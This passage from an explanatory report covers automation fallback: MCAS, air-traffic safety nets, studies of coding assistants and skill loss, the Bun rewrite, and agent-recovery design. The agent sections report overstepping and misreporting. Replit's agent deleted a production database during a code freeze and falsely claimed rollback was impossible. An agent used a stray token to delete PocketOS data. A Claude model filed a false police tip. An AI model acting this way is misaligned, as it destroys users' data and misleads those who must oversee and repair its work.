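In the earlier formula for autopilots, $q \times c$, reliance on one sensor raised $q$, the share of flights with a failure. Repeated activation raised $c$, the chance that a failure ends in an accident. The assumption that pilots would cope led Boeing to underestimate $c$, and it probably also helps explain why the other faults remained in the design, since classifying the failure as more serious would have brought stricter design requirements.

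The Lion Air investigation also attributed the accident only partly to Boeing. It identified nine contributing factors, including weaknesses in the crew's communication and manual flying. According to Malaysiakini, the investigator Nurcahyo Utomo told reporters that the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent.

A realistic test need not have been large to expose the problem. Suppose a third of crews would have lost control when faced with the false sensor reading and everything it set off. The chance that ten crews in a simulator would all have coped is

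$$(2/3)^{10} \approx 1.7\%.$$

Showing that crews are reliable is much harder, and the thirteen Airbus flights that ended safely are too few to show this. Even if 30 crews all cope, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. Such tests are therefore good for rejecting a bad assumption, but they can't support a design that depends entirely on the crew almost never failing.

An FAA team had warned as far back as 1996 that secondary alerts could make it hard for pilots to work out which system had failed. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design. FAA rules already required alerts to be intelligible when several occurred together, but the agency's guidance on safety assessments did not make clear that manufacturers should consider how several alerts would affect the pilots' response.

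### What changed afterwards

The FAA issued an emergency directive after the first crash and an emergency order of prohibition after the second (FAA, 2021). Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree and, if the angle readings are wrong, acts only once. Pilots can always overcome its effect with the control column, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*. These changes protect the fallback to unassisted flying better than an improved checklist would. A crew that is slow to understand what is happening can still fly the aircraft, because the software can no longer keep making their situation worse.

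In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers of the MAX and other airliners to consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots would respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions, to include those methods in its rules and guidance, and to require systems that show crews which problem to deal with first.

Congress acted on part of this in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including details of how they can fail. From the end of 2022, the Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliner types unless their alerting systems help pilots decide what to do first. Congress later exempted designs already awaiting approval, including two more versions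 of the MAX, but required extra safety features on the MAX.

In 2024 the FAA revised its rules on safety assessments for airliner systems. The revision deals mainly with how equipment faults combine, including faults that stay hidden until a second one occurs. Such rules help with $q$ but do little to improve estimates of $c$.

### The alert that controllers are not supposed to need

Air traffic control has traditionally been stricter about some of its automation. Controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and *short-term conflict alert* software uses radar and similar data to warn them up to two minutes before two aircraft get too close. It is a safety net, like AI Consult in the Kenyan clinics.

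The MAX assessment counted on pilots to rescue a failed system. In air traffic control, the temptation is the reverse, to count on a machine to catch human mistakes. International guidance has long excluded this kind of credit. The operational concept of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, excludes collision avoidance systems when determining the calculated level of safety required for keeping aircraft apart.

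EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body for European air traffic, once had a similarly strict policy. It expected service providers to show that they met their safety target without counting safety nets. Brooker (2004), in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets*, described this policy and argued that it was wrong.

EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010) sets out the policy that replaced it. Providers should not rely on a safety net to keep aircraft apart, or use it as the only protection against a known hazard. They can include it among several protections if they explain what happens when it fails, and they can count its benefit when measuring the safety they have achieved. But the accompanying guidance says that the service should "remain tolerably safe without safety nets". In places this guidance is stricter than the policy,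 and says that safety nets should not count as protections at all.

The clearest rule comes from EUROCONTROL's (2017) voluntary guidelines for short-term conflict alert. They recommend a policy under which the alert's "presence is ignored when calculating sector capacity". Sector capacity is the number of aircraft that one controller or a small team can accept in their block of airspace.

### What the rule protects and what it costs

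An air traffic provider that counted on the alert when setting capacity could send more aircraft through each sector, or use fewer controllers for the same traffic. If the alert failed, the controllers would have more aircraft than they could safely handle alone. A screening programme that has given up its second readers has the same weakness. Ignoring the alert when setting capacity prevents this overload by keeping traffic at a level that controllers should be able to manage without it.

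The difference can be large. *Safety Nets* (2017), another EUROCONTROL guide, says that well-run safety nets can cut the remaining risk by up to a factor of ten. Suppose an alert removes 90% of the collision risk while it works and is out of service 1% of the time. If the risk without it is $r$, the average risk is

$$(0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 1)\,r = 0.109\,r.$$

A provider that counts the alert could let $r$ rise to about 9.2 times the safety target and still meet the target on average, but passengers would face that higher risk during an outage. If the provider ignores the alert, the risk during an outage is at the target and the average risk is about a ninth of the target.

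That extra safety limits traffic. The number of pairs of aircraft that could collide grows roughly with the square of the traffic, so in this example the provider that counts the alert could accept about three times as many aircraft. Controllers would be overloaded long before that, but even a small part of the difference could reduce delays or costs. A provider that gets no credit for its alerts in planning might also neglect a cheap improvement to them and spend more on a measure that prevents fewer collisions. These drawbacks partly support Brooker's objection. If the only aim were to minimise average risk for a given budget, it would be hard to justify leaving out a protection that works.

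The rule makes more sense as a limit on how bad an outage can get. Even so, a service that was much safer than required before it had alerts could become less safe than that original baseline and still be "tolerably safe".

The rule also does not control how people behave. EUROCONTROL warns of *risk compensation*, in which controllers who feel protected become less careful without meaning to. Its 2010 guidance recommends training on this, and both documents call for controllers to know when the alert is unavailable. Alert fatigue is also a problem. IFATCA (2025), a paper from the international controllers' federation, proposes policies to reduce nuisance alerts and stop people from switching safety nets off.

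How well actual operations follow the principle is also uncertain. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance A Drive to Move Beyond Compliance Metrics* (2026), an industry paper, says that safety in the busy airspace around airports depends on the combined performance of controllers, pilots and systems that include these alerts. That may accurately describe how accidents are avoided, but it is hard to tell from good results whether controllers would do as well without the alert.

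The 2017 guidelines apply the capacity rule only to safety nets. They treat *decision support tools*, which help controllers plan and can let them handle more traffic, as a separate category that may change how controllers work. A provider that relies on such a tool to raise capacity needs another plan for when the tool is lost, such as quickly reducing the number of aircraft it accepts.

Aircraft designers could not adopt the rule in full, because no airliner can be safe after every failure without help from its pilots. They could apply its principle by relying only on responses that ordinary crews have shown under realistic conditions, and by limiting what the automation can do before anyone responds.

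## Coding assistants and the programmer without them

A programmer who loses a coding assistant usually has more time than a pilot who loses the autopilot. If it happens during routine work, the work is late. A fault in a running service is harder, because customers are waiting and someone has to find the cause unaided. Whether they can depends on their skill, how well they know the code, and their willingness to keep at a problem that the assistant might have solved in a minute.

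The experiments on skill and persistence below used chat assistants, which leave more of the work to the person than current agents do.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a Python program do several things at once. All had used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone could search the web. After up to 35 minutes of coding, they all took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts.

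The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz and the group without it about 65%. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, but the paper calls it 17%, and Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the scores as 50% and 67% in its summary. With only 26 people in each group, the reported effect size is compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

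People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The AI group presumably knew more about Trio after the experiment than before, but they learned less than they would have without AI. Nobody knew Trio at the start, so nobody lost a skill, and "deskilling" is the wrong word, as it was for the pilots who had never learned to hand-fly at high altitude. But an employer who counts on junior programmers becoming experts through their work could still end up with a lower current baseline.

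The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer most needs when the assistant has failed or written something wrong. Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The typical person without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical person with AI. Several of these errors came from misunderstanding the concepts that the quiz tested.

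Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
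| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People in the first three rows scored about 69% on average, at least as well as the group without AI, so using an assistant doesn't have to prevent learning. Those who asked only about concepts also finished slightly faster than the average person without AI. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than spending time on it.

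These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to use the AI. Better programmers may ask better questions, in which case telling everyone to ask about concepts would help less than the table suggests. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to one of these ways of using the assistant.

The quiz also came straight after the tasks and tested knowledge, not whether people could write a Trio program alone. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less of the person. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

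### Giving up without the AI

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what people do just after an assistant is taken away. They ran three randomised trials with a total of 1,222 people recruited online, though none of the trials involved programming.

In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Just over half could use GPT-5, which had been given the answers, on the first 12. They could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning for the last three. People who had used the AI solved 57% of those problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

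Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a person who couldn't do fractions could pass that test with the AI's help. This rule and a check for inattention removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. Removing the same share of the AI group would have excluded about 44 more people. If, as an extreme case, those 44 solved none of the last three problems, the other 141 must have solved about 75% of them, the same share as the people who worked alone. The exclusions could therefore explain the first trial's whole gap even if the AI affected no one.

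Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in a second trial, in which 667 people first did three easy problems unaided. The researchers used only those problems and an attention check to decide whom to exclude. People who had lost the AI solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for the others. They skipped 10%, against 7% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third trial, which tested 201 people on reading comprehension, the differences were larger. People who had lost the AI solved 76% of the problems and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

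The second trial is the best guide to the effect on fractions, and it shows a modest drop. The people without AI also had a panel that later vanished, so the change in layout doesn't explain the result. But their panel showed only solutions they had already seen. Losing an AI that does the work for you is more annoying than losing that panel, so some of the drop may come from annoyance that would soon pass.

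As with Trio, how people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second trial, those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. But those who had the AI and chose not to use it solved 89%. An unused AI can hardly have made people better at fractions, so the groups must have differed in other ways, even though they scored similarly on the three easy problems.

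The Trio experiment and these trials measured effects over only minutes or hours. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the trials don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with months of use. Participants also earned the same whether or not they solved anything, and the researchers told them so, which gave them much less reason to persist than a programmer whose company's service is down.

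*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the longer-term question is hard to answer. Experiments can test what people can do unaided, but only on a small scale. Records of how millions of people use AI contain only assisted work.

### When nobody wants to be in the control group

Experienced programmers built their skills before AI arrived, so in principle researchers could measure what those programmers can still do without it. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unexpected difficulty comparing assisted with unassisted work.

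Its first trial is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Becker and colleagues estimated the change in working time as

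$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1.$$

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. Before the trial they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. The trial used the AI tools available from February to June 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The mistaken belief remains more relevant, because if experienced people can be that wrong about how they work with and without AI, asking them whether they could cope with an outage is a poor substitute for testing them.

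METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the trial ran into problems because many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part for this reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

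METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours unaided. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and half of the time on the other four. The total falls from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If the developer holds back the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial records a saving of only 10%. Data from METR's trial fit this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.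 METR says that most developers and tasks were probably unaffected, which limits the error.

The same reluctance causes a worse problem for measuring the current baseline, $B_t$, which can only be done by having people work without the assistant. Suppose a company's 100 programmers could once fix an average of 80% of a standard set of bugs unaided. Years later, the company asks them to repeat the exercise. Seventy agree and again fix 80%, but the other 30 refuse. The average for all 100 could now be anywhere from 56%, if those 30 can fix none of the bugs, to 86%, if they can fix all of them. Testing the 70 volunteers more often would not narrow that range.

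A developer's refusal to work without AI is not evidence of lost skill, because the developers who dislike working unaided may be those who gain most from AI. But developers who suspect they have become rusty also have a reason to refuse, and the refusal alone doesn't show which reason applies. A company whose developers refuse therefore can't support the claim that they would be no worse off without the assistant than they were before they had it.

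People who agree to work without AI may still use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter instructions, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to verify that people complied.

METR's ideas for future experiments include shorter sessions, higher pay and fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. Employers have an advantage over METR because they can make an occasional unaided exercise part of the job. They would benefit from starting while they still employ people who remember working that way. METR has also published the data from both of its trials, so someone could check whether the ten developers who took part in both had become slower at unaided work by the second. Only a large change would be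 convincing, because the group is so small, the tasks differed and the hardest ones may be missing.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

A skilled programmer can still be helpless in a large program they don't know. Programmers used to get much of their knowledge of a program by writing its code, but an AI can now write code faster than people can read it.

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and many other products depend on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in about a year in the programming language Zig. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig and recurring crashes and memory leaks. Zig programmers have to release memory at the right moment themselves, whereas the compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many mistakes of this kind before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate the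 whole program into Rust in 11 days in May. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then ran up to 64 copies of it at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. At its peak, Claude produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner checked that the reviewing copies were catching errors, read a lot of the code alongside the original, and changed the process when something kept going wrong. He merged the new version once it passed all of Bun's tests on every platform.

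Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has reason to present the project favorably. But the new Bun is in real use. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 of its Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

If Claude became unavailable, the Bun team would have to maintain around 780,000 lines of Rust without it. To fix a bug unaided, a maintainer has to find the responsible code, understand why it is written that way, and predict what else a change will affect. If they read 300 lines an hour, reading everything would take 2,600 hours, or 65 working weeks. Nobody needs to read it all to fix one bug, though. Even in the original baseline, no maintainer knew every line of the Zig version, which would have taken about 45 weeks to read at the same speed.

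### What tests and readable code preserve

Sumner answers that the team's knowledge survived the translation. He had Claude keep the structure of the old program, and says that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust. He prints a function in both languages, and the two versions are nearly identical. The tests also survived, because they were written in a third language, TypeScript. On Linux there are about 60,000 tests with 1.4 million individual checks, and a programmer can run them without AI after every change.

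This is a good answer for the people who wrote the Zig version, although similar-looking code can mislead them. Sumner reports 19 known faults introduced by the translation, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one case, a line of Zig checked a condition and also added a file to a list as part of the check. The Rust line looked equivalent, but Rust drops this type of check from the version that users receive, so the program worked for the developers and failed for some users. A maintainer who read the Rust with Zig habits could easily miss such a fault, and the full test suite had missed it too.

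Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, raised a more general objection. According to 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kelley asked why the tests did not catch the bugs in the original if they are good enough to justify trusting a million lines that no person has reviewed. Part of the answer is that tests can show that the new program gives the same results as the old one in the situations they cover, but memory bugs often appear only in rare circumstances that nobody thought to test. The Rust compiler can catch many of those bugs without AI. For this type of bug, an unaided programmer may be better off with the Rust version than with the Zig one.

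But a maintainer can't learn from a passing test why the code does what it does, so Kelley's objection has some force. He also has a grievance, since Bun was a prominent user of his language. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he writes that Bun's main problem was the quality of its code, well before the translation. If he is right, Bun was already hard to maintain unaided, and the original baseline was lower than the comparison with handwritten code suggests.

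Sumner's answer will weaken over time. New maintainers will not have known the Zig version, much as the later operators in Bainbridge's plants had never run them by hand. The team also plans to gradually rewrite the translated code in more typical Rust, which will make it resemble the original less. And the AI is adding code that never had a human-written original. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted about 15,800 changes by Bun's bot in a month and 790 by Sumner. He quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now "come from Claude prompting Claude".

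Those counts exaggerate the difference, because a bot may save its work in many small steps, so the queue of proposals is more informative. Lockwood (2026) found in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the bot's open proposals rose from 1,277 to 2,475 between 9 and 27 July, or by about 67 a day. According to Piirainen, by mid-August Bun had missed several release dates and gone three months without a stable release. Piirainen and Lockwood are both critics of the project, and late releases are common in software. The team could also ignore the queue in an outage, but it would still have to deal with the bot's changes already in the program, which its members are least likely to know.

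According to *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, a rewrite like Bun's needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely thorough set of tests. Bun had both before it brought in AI. A team without them would have less to fall back on and be less able to tell whether the rewrite had worked.

### Losing one assistant or all of them

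Fable, the Claude model that Sumner used, became unavailable for a time in summer 2026 because of US export controls. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that access has since returned, but does not describe how teams worked without it.

Programmers know when they have lost a model this way, but they need not return to unaided work, because they can switch to another company's model or to one that runs on their own computers. Their performance then depends on how good the substitute is, and it may be far above the original baseline even if their own skills have slipped. Keeping a substitute available is a cheap and sensible precaution against a fault at a single supplier. It gives less protection when the cause affects several suppliers at once, as export controls could, or when a company's security rules permit only one. It also doesn't help with a bug that all the available models fail to solve,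 since the programmer then lacks useful help even though the assistants are working normally.

Plans for when a coding assistant fails often assume that experienced staff will take over. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that naming people as reviewers doesn't show that they can still recognise errors. A software team could test this by putting old bugs with known fixes back into a copy of the program and asking maintainers to repair them without AI. Some of the bugs would be in code that people wrote and others in code that only the AI has worked on. If the bugs are equally hard, a difference in how well maintainers repair the two groups would indicate how much knowledge of the code is missing. If maintainers struggle with both, and their predecessors did not, the more likely problem is lost skill.

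## Coding agents that change things

A programmer can ignore a coding assistant's bad suggestion, but fixing an agent's wrong action takes time and is sometimes impossible.

### What has to be restored

For an agent, the baseline is how things would be if it had not run, which is different from how they were just before it ran. If an agent deletes a shop's orders at 5 p.m. and the owner restores a backup from the previous midnight, the shop is still missing 17 hours of orders that it would have had without the agent.

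How close people can get to this baseline depends on the action:

- They can fully undo some actions, such as an edit to a file whose earlier version they have saved.
- They can undo others at a cost. A deleted database may come back from a backup, but only after hours in which customers could not use the service.
- They cannot undo the rest. A correction can follow a confidential email sent to the wrong person, but that person has still read it.

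The same action can belong in different groups depending on the circumstances. The sender of a mistaken payment may get it back after some effort, or never, depending on who received it. Deleting a database is a disaster only if no good copy exists. Designers can therefore often make an action easier to undo without making the agent more reliable.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds software from a customer's instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was trying it on an app whose production (live) database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. The agent deleted the data even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant it was not to change anything.

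When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function could not restore databases, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. He tried the rollback and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known the recovery options.

This wrong output could have done more harm than the wrong action before it, because if Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. After an accident like this, the platform's recovery tools and support staff are a better guide than the agent that caused it.

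Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Masad also pointed to backups that users can restore with one click, NDTV reports. The separation matters most because it works even when an agent doesn't follow instructions. The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the production database.

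### A cleanup that deleted the wrong things

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, describes a similar accident of his own in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On the night of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a new website. Claude Code worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases to match a written description. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file.

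Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and started creating duplicates. He noticed a suspiciously long list of new items, stopped the process, and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file, and the agent replaced the current one with it without his noticing. The agent then proposed finishing the cleanup with Terraform's destroy command, saying that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This "looked logical" to Grigorev, who let it run. The state file now listed his real systems, so Terraform deleted them.

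They included the database of DataTalks.Club, his platform for online courses, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. The automatic backups disappeared too. Staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, found a copy that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Without that copy, he would have permanently lost the records of older courses. The platform was offline for a day, and his cloud bill rose by about 10% because he had upgraded his support plan to get a faster answer.

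Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself. The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. A person who typed the same command with the same state file would have deleted the same things, but would have had to put the file in place first and might have realised what it listed.

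### Working on a copy, with narrow credentials

If the agent works on a copy, its mistakes damage only the copy. Replit's separate development database would have limited the damage from Lemkin's accident in this way. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had a separate copy of its system for testing, but in April 2026 an agent that was supposed to be working in that copy deleted the production database.

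PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent tried to fix a login problem by deleting some storage. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token that the agent had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete production data at Railway, the company that hosted its systems.

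A copy therefore protects the original only if the agent can't reach the original. Narrow credentials are meant to ensure this by giving an agent access only to what its task requires. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for a single project and even one environment within it, such as the test copy. The token at PocketOS covered a whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which kind to pick.

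A token that worked only in the test copy would have contained the accident. But a token for managing a live service's web addresses has to work in production, so limiting where it works isn't enough. Crane also wants tokens limited by operation, so that one made for web addresses could not delete a database. That seems right, and it would also protect against careless people and stolen tokens.

Narrow credentials can't prevent mistakes within the task. Grigorev had asked his agent to delete cloud resources, so it needed permission to delete them. A credential limited to the new website would have saved the course platform, but only if he had kept the two separate. An agent that answers customers' emails has to be able to send replies, and some will be wrong. A spending limit caps the size of a mistaken payment but doesn't recover the money.

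### Saved versions, delays and backups

Programmers already use *version control*, which records each saved version of their files so they can return to an earlier one. A *checkpoint* does the same for a whole project at one moment. Vanlightly recounts how Gemini CLI, a Google agent, deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was trying it out. Version control makes that kind of loss easy to reverse if the history is also stored somewhere the agent can't delete it.

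Replit's rollback returns a project, including its database, to a checkpoint. According to the company's documentation, quoted by The Stack, it also removes the user's own later edits. Someone who discovers a bad change after an afternoon of work may have to keep the change or lose that work. Frequent checkpoints reduce the amount lost. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't make a password secure again once the agent has published it, since someone may have already copied it. The owner has to change the password and may never find out who used it.

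Delayed deletion is simpler still. When someone deletes storage through Railway's website, the company keeps the data for 48 hours in case they change their mind. Deletions sent directly by software, including the one at PocketOS, had no such delay. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this to another customer, who had lost a database on 13 April. After the PocketOS accident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to these deletions. With that delay, Crane could have reversed the deletion almost as soon as he discovered it.

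Railway stored his backups with the data, and they appeared to have gone too. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct those bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data, but too late to prevent Saturday's disruption.

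Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all had reason to believe their data was gone, and all three got it back. But Grigorev and Crane depended on copies they could not see or restore themselves, and Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Grigorev has since made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night a script also builds a new database from the latest automatic backup and checks that it can read the data, so he will find out about a broken backup before he needs it.

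Even a perfect backup restores only the system it came from. PocketOS's newer customers were missing from the three-month-old copy, but Stripe, which processed their payments, was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out. A backup from the previous hour would have left far fewer customers in that position, but it still could not have recalled a message or payment that an agent had sent since then.

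### Errors that nobody notices

Grigorev and Crane soon learned of the damage because their services stopped working. Other wrong actions give no such signal. Anthropic disclosed one in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). On 18 July, during a test, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic found the tip in its logs 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, CBS News (2026) reports. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the tip probably did little harm.

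After a delay like that, most of the protections above would have expired. A 48-hour window would have closed ten weeks earlier. If an agent wrongly changes some prices or addresses and the company keeps its backups for 30 days, then by day 72 every backup contains the error. The company needs a log of what the agent changed, including the old values, and someone has to read it. Keeping the log is easy, but reading it takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

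### Asking a person first

An agent can also propose a change and leave a person to apply it. Railway's website collects proposed changes into a list, and none of them takes effect until someone approves the list. In May 2026 a customer, danniel-porto, complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent had erased his data. Railway's support bot replied that his screenshots showed the deletion as discarded, so it had never happened. If the bot was right, the approval step kept the deletion from taking effect, though the customer thought it already had. The same step would have held the PocketOS deletion for approval if it had applied to commands sent directly by software.

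Approval can also become a habit, through the same automation bias as in the experiments with wrong advice. The form of the request matters too. Grigorev realised something was wrong and stopped it when he saw a list of what Terraform was about to create, but he let the agent use the destroy command after it gave him a sensible reason. An approval request should show what the command will delete, in this case a database with two and a half years of coursework, because the reason can be sound even when the command does something else. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

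That is a reasonable rule for one engineer with a few systems, but it doesn't scale to an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. A reviewer with half an hour could give each action 1.8 seconds. If 990 of them are easy to undo and need no review, the reviewer has three minutes for each of the other ten. This requires sorting the actions correctly, and the agent should not do the sorting. In its later explanation to Crane, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused an agent's behaviour, but Railway's system could have determined for certain which data was live.

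### More actions, fewer errors per action

Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, and $u$ the average cost that remains after people have undone what they can, including the cost of the repair. The expected loss per action is $p \times u$. An agent that takes $n$ actions a day has an expected daily loss of

$$n \times p \times u.$$

In an invented example, the average wrong action does $10,000 of damage and people can undo 95% of it, so $u$ is $500. A company replaces its agent with a newer one that makes a tenth as many errors per action but takes 20 times as many actions because it is faster and more trusted.

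| | Actions a day | Chance of error | Cost left after repair | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 50 | 1 in 500 | $500 | $50 |
| Newer agent | 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $500 | $100 |
| Newer agent, better recovery | 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $100 | $20 |

Although the newer agent is ten times more reliable, the company loses twice as much with it. Letting people undo 99% of the damage instead of 95% more than offsets the increase, without any change to the agent.

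The newer agent can still be worth buying despite its higher daily loss, because it does 20 times as much work and the loss per action falls from $1 to 10 cents. The comparison should also include the mistakes people would make doing the same work. But the company gets the benefit of the extra work, while its customers may bear much of the loss, as the rental firms did.

The average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrong actions cost nothing after repair and the other costs $50,000. The average is still $500. The newer agent makes one wrong action every five days, so it causes a $50,000 loss about once in 500 days. A company has about a 48% chance of getting through a year without one, so it could easily conclude from a good first year that it didn't need the backups.

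## An accounting firm that switched off its software

In 2015, a Finnish accounting firm withdrew a program that its accountants had relied on for seven years, and found that they had lost knowledge that, unlike a deleted database, could not be restored from a backup. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, call the firm AccComp to protect its identity.

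AccComp had nearly 1,000 employees and did the accounts of other companies, some of which owned many buildings and machines. Its accountants had to record how much value these fixed assets lost each year, under accounting rules and tax rules that often gave different figures. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, but the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years it has written off €20,000 in its accounts and €43,750 for tax. Someone has to record the €23,750 difference and carry it forward, or the books stop matching and the error becomes hard to trace.

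Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand, with some help from a customised module in the firm's main business system. Then the firm bought specialised software. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated both sets of figures, produced a report laid out like the tax form, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The software was an older kind of automation than today's AI, but the firm came to depend on it in much the same way.

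### How the loss stayed hidden

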